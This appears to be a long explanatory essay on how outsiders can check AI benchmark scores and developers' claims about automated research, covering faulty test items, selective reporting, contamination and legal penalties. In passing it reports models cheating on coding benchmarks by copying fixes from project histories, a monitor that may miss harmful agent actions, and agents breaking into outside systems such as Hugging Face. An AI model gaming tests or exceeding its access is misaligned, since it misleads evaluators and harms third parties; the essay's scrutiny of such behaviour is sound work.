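An outsider can check a scoring rule by rescoring the attempts under a different rule and seeing how much the result changes. This requires records of the attempts, or at least an evaluator who publishes scores under several rules, as METR did. A tester with access to the tasks can also close a loophole and run the model again. For example, The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the company Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark SWE-bench Pro because some models copied fixes from the projects' own change histories. A tester could prevent this by deleting the later history before giving the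 model the code.

Neither check catches cheating that nobody has noticed. Under METR's usual rule, a model that hides its cheating well will score higher than an equally able model that cheats openly.

### Faulty questions

A model can also lose marks for correct work. Each problem in SWE-bench Verified comes from a real open-source project. The model gets a bug report and the project's code, and its fix has to pass hidden tests. Those tests were written for the original human fix, so they can depend on details that aren't in the report. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test that requires a function called get_annotation. A model could fix the bug correctly and still fail because it used another name.

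OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). Most of the faulty problems had tests that required a particular implementation or checked for features missing from the description. The 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so if no model can solve them honestly, the highest honest score is about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real progress.

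The audit covered only problems that a model had failed, so it could not find the opposite fault, where a model appears to solve a problem because lax tests accept a bad fix.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In the audit, which OpenAI describes in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. That estimate could be too low, because the engineers didn't review the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged.

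This time, some faults could raise scores and others could lower them. The engineers' main complaint about 9.4% of the benchmark was that the tests would accept an incomplete fix. The best models had already reached 80.3% on this benchmark. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model with that score must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory.

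Mathematics benchmarks have the same problem. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems with answers that software can check. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 or so problems and removed another 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar. The old scores were therefore reasonable for comparing models but unreliable as a measure of how much of this mathematics a model could do.

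Outsiders can audit any benchmark whose questions are public. A good place to start is with questions where models from several companies give the same "wrong" answer. Independent mistakes would usually differ, so a shared answer suggests that the answer key may be wrong. Models trained on similar text can share a mistake, though, so a person still has to read the question. The audit should also include some questions that the models got right, to catch tests that are too easy to pass.

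### Reporting the best of many results

A developer can mislead readers with accurate scores by testing many times and reporting only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that some developers privately tested several versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and made only the best one public. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4.

Suppose all 27 variants were equally good. Each one's measured rating would be its true rating plus some luck in the votes. If the luck follows the usual bell curve, a single variant has a 2.5% chance of being rated at least 1.96 standard errors too high. The chance that this happens to at least one of the 27 is 1 − 0.975²⁷, or about 50%. On average, the top-rated variant's rating is almost exactly two standard errors too high.

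| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best one, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

An Arena rating based on 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents has a standard error of about 11 points. If 27 equally good models were each rated this way, the highest rating would be about 22 points too high, as if that model would beat an equal one 53% of the time. This apparent advantage is small in any one comparison, but it is enough to move a model several places where the leaders are close together.

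Meta's variants presumably differed in ability. If so, picking the top scorer selects for ability as well as luck, and its score is inflated by less than if they were all equal.

Measuring the chosen variant again can show how much of its score was luck, because good luck in the first set of votes doesn't carry over to the second. An outsider can do this by watching the rating after release. If the site keeps the original 1,000 votes and adds 9,000 new ones, an excess of 22 points due to luck should shrink to about 2. Remeasuring won't help if the developer picked the variant whose style visitors like, since new visitors will probably like it too.

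The same effect can inflate scores on a launch page like OpenAI's, which gives the best score at any effort setting. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that a draft sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, while the page published later gave over 99.9%. In ARC Prize's results, Astra scored 98.6% at maximum effort and 99.9% two settings lower, at "high". The change is what we would expect if OpenAI had replaced the maximum-effort score with the best score from all six settings.

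Forlini found other changes by comparing archived copies of the launch page, which anyone can do. Astra's listed hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. Claude Fable 5.1's listed score on the hardest FrontierMath problems went from 87.8% to 78%, then to 83%. Some edits helped competitors, such as those that raised two Claude models' scores on a medical benchmark. OpenAI told Forlini it had made fixes so that the numbers represented its best estimate of the available models' performance.

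Archived copies show that a number changed but not why. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, suspect that companies rerun tests under different conditions to get better marketing figures. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the changes, because the model version, its settings and the grading often still change in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to say what they changed whenever they revise a score, which would make it much easier to tell a correction from a lucky rerun.

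### Developers who have seen the questions

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, where the previous best was 2.0%. The public then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the arrangement and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed problems, and according to The Decoder, most believed only Epoch AI would use them.

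Epoch AI had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the problems, according to a comment quoted in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. But a developer that keeps such a promise can still benefit from access, because it can try several prompts, harnesses or versions of a model on the problems and keep whichever does best.

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested OpenAI's released version of o3, which scored about 10%. There are possible innocent explanations for the gap between this and OpenAI's 25%. BusinessGhana reports that Epoch AI suggested OpenAI might have used a stronger harness or more computation, and that the two tests used different sets of problems, 180 for OpenAI and 290 for Epoch AI. Dataconomy (2025) adds that OpenAI's research chief had attributed the 25% to aggressive computing settings, and that OpenAI's December results had also included a lower score in line with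 Epoch AI's. OpenAI's Wenda Zhou said the released o3 was better optimised for real-world use and speed.

These explanations account for the gap quite well without assuming any cheating. They also mean that the 25% did not apply to the product customers could buy.

The best test for unfair access is a holdout, a set of questions that the developer can't see. Suppose a model solves 25% of 250 problems whose solutions its developer has, and 10% of 50 whose solutions it doesn't have. The standard error of the difference is

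√(0.25 × 0.75/250 + 0.10 × 0.90/50) ≈ 0.05

or 5 points, so a gap of 15 points would be strong evidence that the two sets differ. A gap of 5 points could easily be chance. The holdout may also just be harder, so Epoch AI would have to check whether models from companies with no access show the same gap.

Outsiders without the holdout can make a rougher check by comparing a developer's scores with its rivals'. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of FrontierMath, but on the hardest tier, OpenAI's launch page lists both its GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 83%. A developer evidently doesn't need OpenAI's access to score that high, but the comparison can't show whether access contributed to Astra's 97.6%.

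### Contamination

Training data can contain the test questions even if the developer didn't intend it. The bug reports and fixes behind SWE-bench Verified are on the public web, where developers collect training text. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The hidden tests for one of these problems checked a setting called edit_only, which the bug report did not specify. The model's reasoning shows that it had learned of the setting from a later version of the software.

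OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, for up to 15 turns, to test what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only the task's ID. Anyone who can use a model can try this, and a word-for-word answer is hard to explain unless the model has seen the material before. But a model that can't recite a question may still have seen it, and that exposure may have raised its score.

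There are also less direct tests:

- Fresh questions. The tester writes new questions of the same kind after the model's training has ended, and checks whether its score falls. New competition problems and recent bug reports can serve the purpose. The new questions may simply be harder, so the tester needs a comparison group, such as people or an older model that can't have seen either set. If the suspect model falls from 80% to 65% and the older one from 60% to 55%, roughly 10 points still need explaining. This test misses a developer that trained heavily on one type of question, because its model will do just as well on new questions of that type.
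- Altered questions. The tester changes the names, the numbers or the order of the options in an old question. A model that has memorised the answer "42" will still say 42 when the right answer is now 57. A model that has memorised the method will pass. The test can also raise a false alarm, because the new numbers may make the arithmetic harder, or because the model is easily confused by small changes to questions it has never seen.
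- Question order. The order of the questions in a benchmark's file is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file has no reason to expect that order. The tester finds the probability that the model gives to the whole file in its published order, then does the same for 99 random orders. If the published order is the most probable of the 100, there is only a 1% chance that this is luck.

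The question-order test is unusual because its false-alarm rate is known exactly, without any assumptions about how hard the questions are or how the model works. But it detects only copies of the file that keep the order, so it would miss a website that discussed the questions one at a time. It also requires the model's probabilities for the text it reads, which companies that sell closed models often don't provide. Even a clear positive result would not show how many points the contamination added to the model's score.

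### Whether customers get the model that earned the score

ARC Prize tested a preview of o3 in December 2024 and the released version the following April. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than originally measured* reports that the released model did significantly worse. Meta admitted that its published Llama 4 scores came from a different version than the one it gave developers, but denied artificially boosting them. Forlini notes that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

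Outsiders can sometimes spot a mismatch between a published score and the product sold just by checking the developer's list of products. OpenAI at one point raised Sol's score on ExploitBench, a hacking test, from 5.5% to 11.5% on its launch page. It later told Forlini that it might reverse the change, because the higher score came from a reasoning level that it doesn't sell for Sol.

Other mismatches need a statistical test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so even two answers from one model will usually differ. What matters is whether two sets of answers differ by more than chance would produce:

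1. The tester sends the same prompts, with the same settings, to both models and collects many answers from each.
2. The tester picks a measure of how far apart the two sets are, such as the difference in how often a certain word appears.
3. The tester mixes all the answers together, splits them at random into two new sets, and measures the difference again. Repeating this a thousand times shows what differences chance produces.
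4. If the real difference is larger than nearly all of the random ones, the answers probably came from different models.

Suppose the prompt asks for a random animal, and one model says "cat" in 30% of 300 answers while the other says it in 20%. If the models were identical, a difference that large would occur by chance only about once in 200 tries. Combining many prompts can reveal much smaller changes.

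This works best for models with public weights, the numbers learned in training. An outsider can run the original model and compare it with what a hosting company sells under the same name. With a closed model, only the developer has the version that was benchmarked, so outsiders need saved answers from the benchmark run. If none were saved, they can collect answers on launch day and at least detect later changes.

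A new safety filter or a habit of giving shorter answers would also change the test's result, even if the model were as capable as before. Yet short prompts about animals may not reveal that a company has cut how much the model reasons on hard problems. To detect that, the tester has to rerun some of the benchmark, which costs more and brings back all the difficulties of matching the harness. A dishonest seller could also recognise the test prompts and send them to the better model.

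### Sampling error

Even a flawless test gives an uncertain score, because a different set of equally good questions would have given a slightly different one. For a score p on n independent questions, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A score of 60% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way on a 50-question test and about 4 points on a 500-question test. Ten times as many questions make the score only about three times as precise.

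FrontierMath's hardest tier has 43 problems, and Epoch AI has published two of them, which leaves 41 unpublished. Astra's 97.6% is 40 out of 41. Fable 5.1's score on the launch page fell from 87.8% (36 problems) to 78% (32), then rose to 83% (34). A score of 83% on 41 problems has a margin of error of almost 12 points.

When two models answer the same questions, their separate margins of error overstate the uncertainty about which is better, because luck in the choice of questions affects both. The comparison depends only on the questions that one model solved and the other missed. Astra solved six more problems than Fable 5.1. If Fable 5.1 also missed the one problem that Astra missed, the models differ on six problems, and Astra solved all six. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that lopsided about 3% of the time. If Fable 5.1 solved the problem that Astra missed, the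 split is seven to one, and the chance rises to about 7%. Astra is probably better at these problems in either case, but the evidence is weaker than the gap between 97.6% and 83% makes it seem.

Small gaps between top models' scores are common. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) describes an analysis of 60 widely used benchmarks, 29 of which had high or very high saturation, meaning the top models' scores were too close together to distinguish the models well.

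Readers can calculate these margins themselves, but only if they know how many questions the test had. Reuel and Hardy complained that Astra's system card, the technical document that accompanies the model, omits this number for OpenAI's internal hallucination test. A rate of 4.2% would have a margin of about 1.8 points with 500 questions and about 0.6 with 5,000. The margin covers only chance in which questions were chosen, so a longer test would not correct for a bad harness or a wrong answer key.

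### Publishing results question by question

A reader who knew which problems each model had solved could tell whether the split between Astra and Fable 5.1 was six to nothing or seven to one. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that testers should routinely publish each question, the test conditions, the model's answer and its score. Every benchmark run already produces these data, but testers usually discard them once they have the total. Outsiders could also use them to rescore disputed answers and look for faulty questions. To show that publishing such data is feasible, the paper introduces OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 questions.

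One objection to publishing a test is that models can learn its answers, as they did with some of the answers in SWE-bench Verified, which was public. The paper considers this objection manageable and proposes that the archive record each question's use, release status and reported contamination. But recording contamination doesn't undo it, so a developer that wants an uncontaminated score next year has good reason to keep its questions private now.

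But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding errors in a benchmark. Nearly all of FrontierMath's problems were private, and errors in 42% of them went uncorrected until June 2026, more than a year and a half after Epoch AI announced the benchmark. During that time, OpenAI and others used it to advertise their models.

Testers can publish more than a total score without releasing their questions. They could number the questions and list which ones each model got right. This would allow proper comparisons between models and give developers almost nothing to train on. Outsiders still couldn't find faulty questions, because they would need to read the text.

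A benchmark maker could let outsiders check for faulty problems by publishing a small random sample and no longer using those problems for scoring. If 42% of the problems are faulty, the chance that 12 randomly chosen ones are all sound is 0.58¹², or about 0.1%. FrontierMath has 12 public problems, but a sample is a guide to the rest only if the maker draws it at random and doesn't check those problems more carefully than the others. Experts would also need to work through the sample, which takes several hours for a typical FrontierMath problem and days for the hardest.

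## Claims that only the developer can observe

None of these checks works on a company's claims about its own research. When Anthropic says that Claude leads a quarter of its research, readers have only Anthropic's word for it. Courts face a similar problem when a witness stands to gain from being believed. They still hear the testimony, and ask how likely the witness would be to give it if it were false.

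### How far a claim should move a reader

In an invented example, a developer announces that its agents can now do a certain internal job without help. Before the announcement, a reader thought this was as likely to be true as false. There is a 95% chance that the developer would announce it if it were true, and still a 60% chance if it were false, perhaps because the staff are optimistic or picked a flattering way to measure it.

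In 200 cases like this, 100 true and 100 false, the reader would hear 95 true announcements and 60 false ones. The chance that this announcement is true is therefore 95/155, or about 61%, which is only 11 points above the 50% chance the reader started with.

The same calculation is easier to extend in odds:

odds after = odds before × P(claim if true) / P(claim if false)

The announcement multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. If an outsider then runs a check that gives the right answer nine times in ten, a pass raises the odds by another factor of 9, to about 14 to 1, and the reader should be about 93% confident. A failure lowers confidence to about 15%. These figures assume that the check's errors are independent of the developer's. A checker who relies on the developer's data may repeat the developer's mistake, in which case a pass raises the odds by much less than a factor of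 9.

This developer's silence would be more informative than its announcement. It stays silent in 45 of the 200 cases, and the claim is true in only five of those 45 (11%).

Most of the disagreement about developers' claims is really about how often they would make such a claim if it were false:

| Chance of making the claim if it is false | Reader's confidence after hearing it |
|---|---|
| 95% | 50% |
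| 60% | 61% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 5% | 95% |

A stock market listing or close competition for customers makes a developer more likely to make a false claim. Penalties and the prospect of a later check make it less likely. Outsiders can check whether a company released a product by March as promised, but they can't check whether its researchers feel more productive. Past accuracy matters too, though mostly for claims of the same kind. Weil's mistaken post about ten Erdős problems is a reason to doubt OpenAI's announcements of new mathematical results, but little reason to doubt its count of its graphics chips.

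### Anthropic's automation index

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. The index uses an Epoch AI scale, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains. At AL0, AI does none of the work. At AL3, it does large portions of a task under close human direction, and at AL4 it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, no human is involved.

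Anthropic uses "leads" for AL4, where a person still sets the task and supervises it, though the word could suggest that Claude directs the research. Anthropic says Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* stresses that Anthropic isn't claiming Claude can build its own successor.

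Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other work records, and used its own models to make the ratings. The company acknowledges that there is no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. A judge that favours Claude could inflate the figure, but a constant bias of that kind can't explain the rise. If the judge had wrongly put one task in ten at AL4, the February figure would have been about 10%, and Anthropic reported under 1%.

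A change in the judging model's bias could have changed the ratings since February. The judge might be a newer model than the one that rated February's work, or agents might now write more of the records it reads. Many tasks may also have moved close to the border between AL3 and AL4, where even a slight bias would change many ratings. Anthropic could test for these problems by having engineers rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings, and by having another company's model rate the same records. Campbell (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, reports that Anthropic believes other developers could reproduce the index with third-party validation.

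Even a perfect index of who does the work would not measure how much faster it gets done. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's best internal model in October put their own productivity at about 12 times what it would be without AI. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which used the company's internal data, estimates that Anthropic's models are improving only about twice as fast as they did before October 2025.

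Both figures could be right. If half of the work went 12 times as fast and the other half went no faster, the whole would take about 54% of the original time (0.5 + 0.5/12), a speed-up of about 1.8. There are also reasons to doubt the higher figure. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it comes from informal Slack polls, which METR considered very weak evidence because staff put little effort into their answers. When staff reported a fourfold gain from an earlier model, Mythos, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gave a low-confidence guess that their labour had really sped up by a factor of about 1.55.

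Anthropic's September post also covers how it supervises its agents. Mint reports that the agents made more than a billion decisions in August and that an automatic monitor blocked about one in 47,000. That may mean the agents rarely try anything harmful, or that the monitor misses most of the harmful things they try. To tell which, Anthropic would have to plant some harmful actions and report how many the monitor caught.

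### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI claimed in September to have built an "automated research intern", a goal for which its chief executive, Sam Altman, had set the deadline in October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and published the result itself.

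Setting the goal in advance counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company risked missing it in public. But the goal left room for interpretation. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described it as an "autonomous" research intern that could handle tasks that take a person a few days. OpenAI's September definition kept the task length but dropped the autonomy. Anyone who had bet in March on an autonomous intern could reasonably dispute the result.

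The evidence also does not fully meet the definition. OpenAI estimates each task's difficulty by how long a person would need and uses an AI classifier to decide whether the agent succeeded. The text of its post gives an intervention rate for tasks of four to eight hours but not for tasks of a few days.

The success rates leave out sessions whose outcome the classifier couldn't determine. Suppose that, out of 100 sessions, the agent clearly succeeds in 40 and clearly fails in 20, and the classifier can't determine the outcome of the other 40. The published success rate would be 67% (40 of 60), but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. OpenAI could narrow this range by having researchers review a sample of the uncertain cases.

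Many of the other figures describe how much OpenAI uses its agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computation a day at customer prices, and the top tenth more than $7,000. eWeek says the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, and the same applies to these figures. A company that gets its own product at cost may also use it for work that would not be worth the customer price.

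Some of the everyday evidence is more persuasive. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels have also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the traffic. Researchers presumably stopped asking colleagues because the agents' answers were good enough. They had little apparent reason to do so to help with marketing, but OpenAI did choose which channel to show.

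### An outside test of AI research

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested research ability without relying on a developer's records. The researchers took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a top AI conference, with six days, $3,000 of model use, graphics chips for experiments and access to the web. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the results. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

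They preferred the original authors to ordinary peer review because peer review is unreliable. When the NeurIPS conference had two committees judge the same submissions, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would be rejected if the review were repeated. A developer could also submit many AI-written papers and mention only the accepted ones.

Both papers failed clearly, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, many of them close to the authors' own, but abandoned them after weak experiments on small datasets. One planned to explore for 42 hours and settled on a method after five. Automatic reviewers raised many of the objections that human graders later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

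The agents did much better at the engineering. They repaired rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments with almost no help, apart from a fix for a fault in the harness. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve.

These results don't necessarily contradict OpenAI, which claimed only that its system could do well-defined tasks under human direction. Kirgis and colleagues gave their agents open-ended questions and hardly any direction. An agent that could do the engineering but not choose a promising approach would fail their test and still fit OpenAI's definition. The study is better evidence against interpreting "research intern" as someone who can take over a project.

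The sample of two papers is also very small. The surveyed collaborators' median forecast was a 30% chance of an acceptable paper. If that were the true rate, both papers would fail about half the time (0.7² = 49%), so the two rejections alone can't rule out a 30% rate. How the agents failed is more convincing than the count, particularly since GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when it attempted one of the questions in a different harness. But the graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions their own way. Astra and the newest Claude models might also do better.

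Finally, Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the work at a leading developer requires open-ended research. If most of it is improving a number that a computer can check, agents with poor research judgement could still speed up the work a great deal.

They also noticed that OpenAI advertised a claim in July that its 81-page system card doesn't mention. The company said GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model, Luna, and saved researchers several weeks. Readers should put less weight on a claim that appears in the advertising but not in the technical document, though the omission doesn't make it false.

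### Reports that a model is not dangerous

Developers want high scores on a launch page, but they often want low ones in a safety report. Stein-Perlman (2025), in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, examined reports in which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued that their models weren't too dangerous to release. He complained that the companies usually failed to explain how their test results supported this conclusion.

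OpenAI's o3 took four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. It did well on the first and matched or substantially beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. It didn't say what score would have changed this conclusion. OpenAI also said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking challenges, although one of its systems, Deep Research, had solved 70% of them. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Claude Opus 4, which it thought might be dangerous, but a weaker model could still be dangerous.

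A score of 70% is evidence that a model is safe only if a dangerous model would probably have scored higher. Unless the developer says what score it would expect from a dangerous model, readers can't tell whether the test supports the claim that its model is safe.

Stein-Perlman's second complaint was that developers didn't try hard enough to get good results from their models. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic got a score of 0.24 from Claude Sonnet 3.7. METR had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic warned that the scores weren't directly comparable, but Stein-Perlman thought it should have explained why. Google DeepMind reported about 0.15 on its one test of AI research, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow several attempts.

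The 2026 reports only partly answer these complaints. METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the staff survey, an important part of the argument, provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. The report also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously before automating all of it.

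METR could judge Anthropic's argument better than most readers could. According to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. If the argument was still weak with that extra material, the public had even less reason to accept it. Anthropic's conclusion may still have been right, even if its argument was weak.

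Later system cards are more specific. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that Anthropic estimated in the card for Claude Opus 5.5 that AI had sped up its progress by a factor of at least 1.5, and in the card for Haiku 5.5 by about 1.7. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, where AI systems develop their own successors with little or no human help.) Outsiders can compare such estimates with a threshold and with later evidence, which is much of what Stein-Perlman asked for. But the estimates don't help with biological weapons, where his examples were the most worrying.

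### Admissions against interest

What developers say about themselves is still worth considering, because they know things that nobody else can observe. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up its own development. This is correct, because a benchmark measures a model and not the company using it. Between July and October, Anthropic trained three models that it had not released. Adding them to the data raised the estimated speed-up from 1.7 to 1.9, a correction that nobody outside the company could have made alone. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report from a research centre at Georgetown University, says that the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases by companies.

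Some of these releases deserve more trust because they hurt the developer that makes them, just as lawyers give extra weight to an admission against interest. Suppose a developer with a real weakness would admit it 30% of the time, while a developer without that weakness would claim to have it only 2% of the time. Then an admission multiplies the odds that the weakness is real by 15, which raises a reader's confidence from 50% to about 94%. In the earlier example, reaching that level required both the announcement and an independent check.

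OpenAI made an admission of this kind when it said that most of its longer successful tasks needed human help. Anthropic made another when it disclosed, as Mint reported, that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in one week of July went to safety work. A company that presents itself as especially careful is unlikely to invent such a low figure, although Anthropic calls it a conservative estimate.

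It's not always clear where a developer's interest lies. Until November, Anthropic's published figures did not show a sustained doubling of its research speed. That was disappointing advertising for a company that sells AI as a way to work faster, so it looked like an admission against interest and therefore like good evidence. But a low estimate also keeps Anthropic below the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own set of safety rules.

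METR's findings suggest that the second interest deserved attention. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's view that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Thezvi reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the threshold has probably been crossed already. Anthropic may have been cautious because its data were poor, and METR would not be surprised by a true factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. METR's main index is also modelled on Epoch AI's scale and shares its doubtful spacing. Still, it would have been overconfident to treat the absence of a doubling as a reliable admission.

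Anthropic's response in November went more clearly against its own interest. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He also accepted that the company's heavy redactions made METR's work harder to check.

### Whether warnings are also advertising

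Developers also warn that their products may be dangerous. These warnings can serve their interests even though they look like statements against interest, because a developer who says a system might outwit its makers is also telling customers and investors that it is very capable. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, observes that OpenAI published its claims about faster research on the same September weekend that Pachocki, its chief scientist, described the growing dangers and called for a slowdown. Willison (2026) joked that recursive self-improvement seemed to be OpenAI's "new AGI".

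The suspicion is reasonable, but a warning that helps sell shares can still be true and sincere. A more useful test is whether the company behaves differently from one that didn't believe its own warning, and the best evidence is what the company gives up.

OpenAI limited its own work as well as issuing a warning, which a company that only wanted publicity would not have needed to do. It paused part of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August it also restricted its work on Astra to more secure environments because the model might have critical hacking abilities.

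In the week after the August restrictions, the chips devoted to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work that OpenAI analysed. However, OpenAI moved much of that capacity to other models, which offset about 85% of the drop. This is another admission from OpenAI's own post, and it suggests that restricting one model may not slow a company down much.

Readers have less reason to suspect advertising when a warning comes from an employee who is leaving. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Jacob Coxon, who left Anthropic in September, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". He is unlikely to have given up his job just to promote a product. His departure shows that he believed the warning, but one employee's belief is limited evidence of how capable the models are.

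### Penalties for false claims

US securities law can penalize false claims, because it forbids misleading investors about a material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. The main rule, Rule 10b-5, covers misleading omissions as well as false statements, and applies to private companies' shares too. Investors who sue under it have to show that the company knew it was misleading them or was reckless. The standard is stricter for the registration statement a company files before listing its shares, where an honest mistake about a material fact can be enough to make the company liable. Anthropic was planning to list in November, according to KSL, so the stricter standard would apply to any claims about Claude in its registration statement.

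In January 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) applied securities law to a claim about automation. Presto Automation had told investors that its voice system for taking drive-through orders eliminated the need for human order-takers. The SEC found that people had to step in on the vast majority of orders. Without admitting or denying the findings, Presto accepted an order to stop violating the law, and the SEC imposed no fine. The case depended on how often a human intervened, which is also what readers most need to know about research agents.

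The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on deceptive business practices, which requires advertisers to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company meant to deceive anyone. In 2025 it took action against Workado, which had advertised that its tool for detecting AI-written text was 98% accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing found the tool 53% accurate on general text, because the underlying model worked well only on academic writing. The final order bars Workado from making such claims without competent and reliable evidence.

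Both cases ended in settlements with small companies, so neither tested the law at trial. They also involved specific claims, whereas "the world's most intelligent model" is harder to challenge because US courts usually treat vague boasts as puffery that no reasonable buyer relies on. "Leads" and "research intern" fall between specific claims and vague boasts. The companies published definitions of both terms, and a statement that fits its published definition is hard to call false, even if many readers take it to mean more.

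The phrase "according to our measurements" doesn't fully protect a company either. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about registration statements, the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion isn't a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead investors if the company omits important facts about how it formed the opinion. A developer that reports a success rate therefore has a legal as well as a scientific reason to say which tasks it excluded.

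Investigators can also demand internal records that outsiders can't see. thezvi relays a suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic for what METR saw. Inventing an exact figure about internal work is riskier than making a vague boast, because those records could later contradict it. The same figure deserves a little more trust in a listing document than in a blog post.

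## What independent evaluators can establish

Subpoenas are a slow way to check what a developer says about itself. Checking would be easier if someone the company doesn't control could study its records, run its models and publish the results. Holz observes in *Who checks what AI can do?*, a short piece in *Science*, that the most important findings about the most advanced AI are also the hardest to verify. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had compromised other organisations' systems, and nobody outside those companies could have discovered or reproduced what happened.

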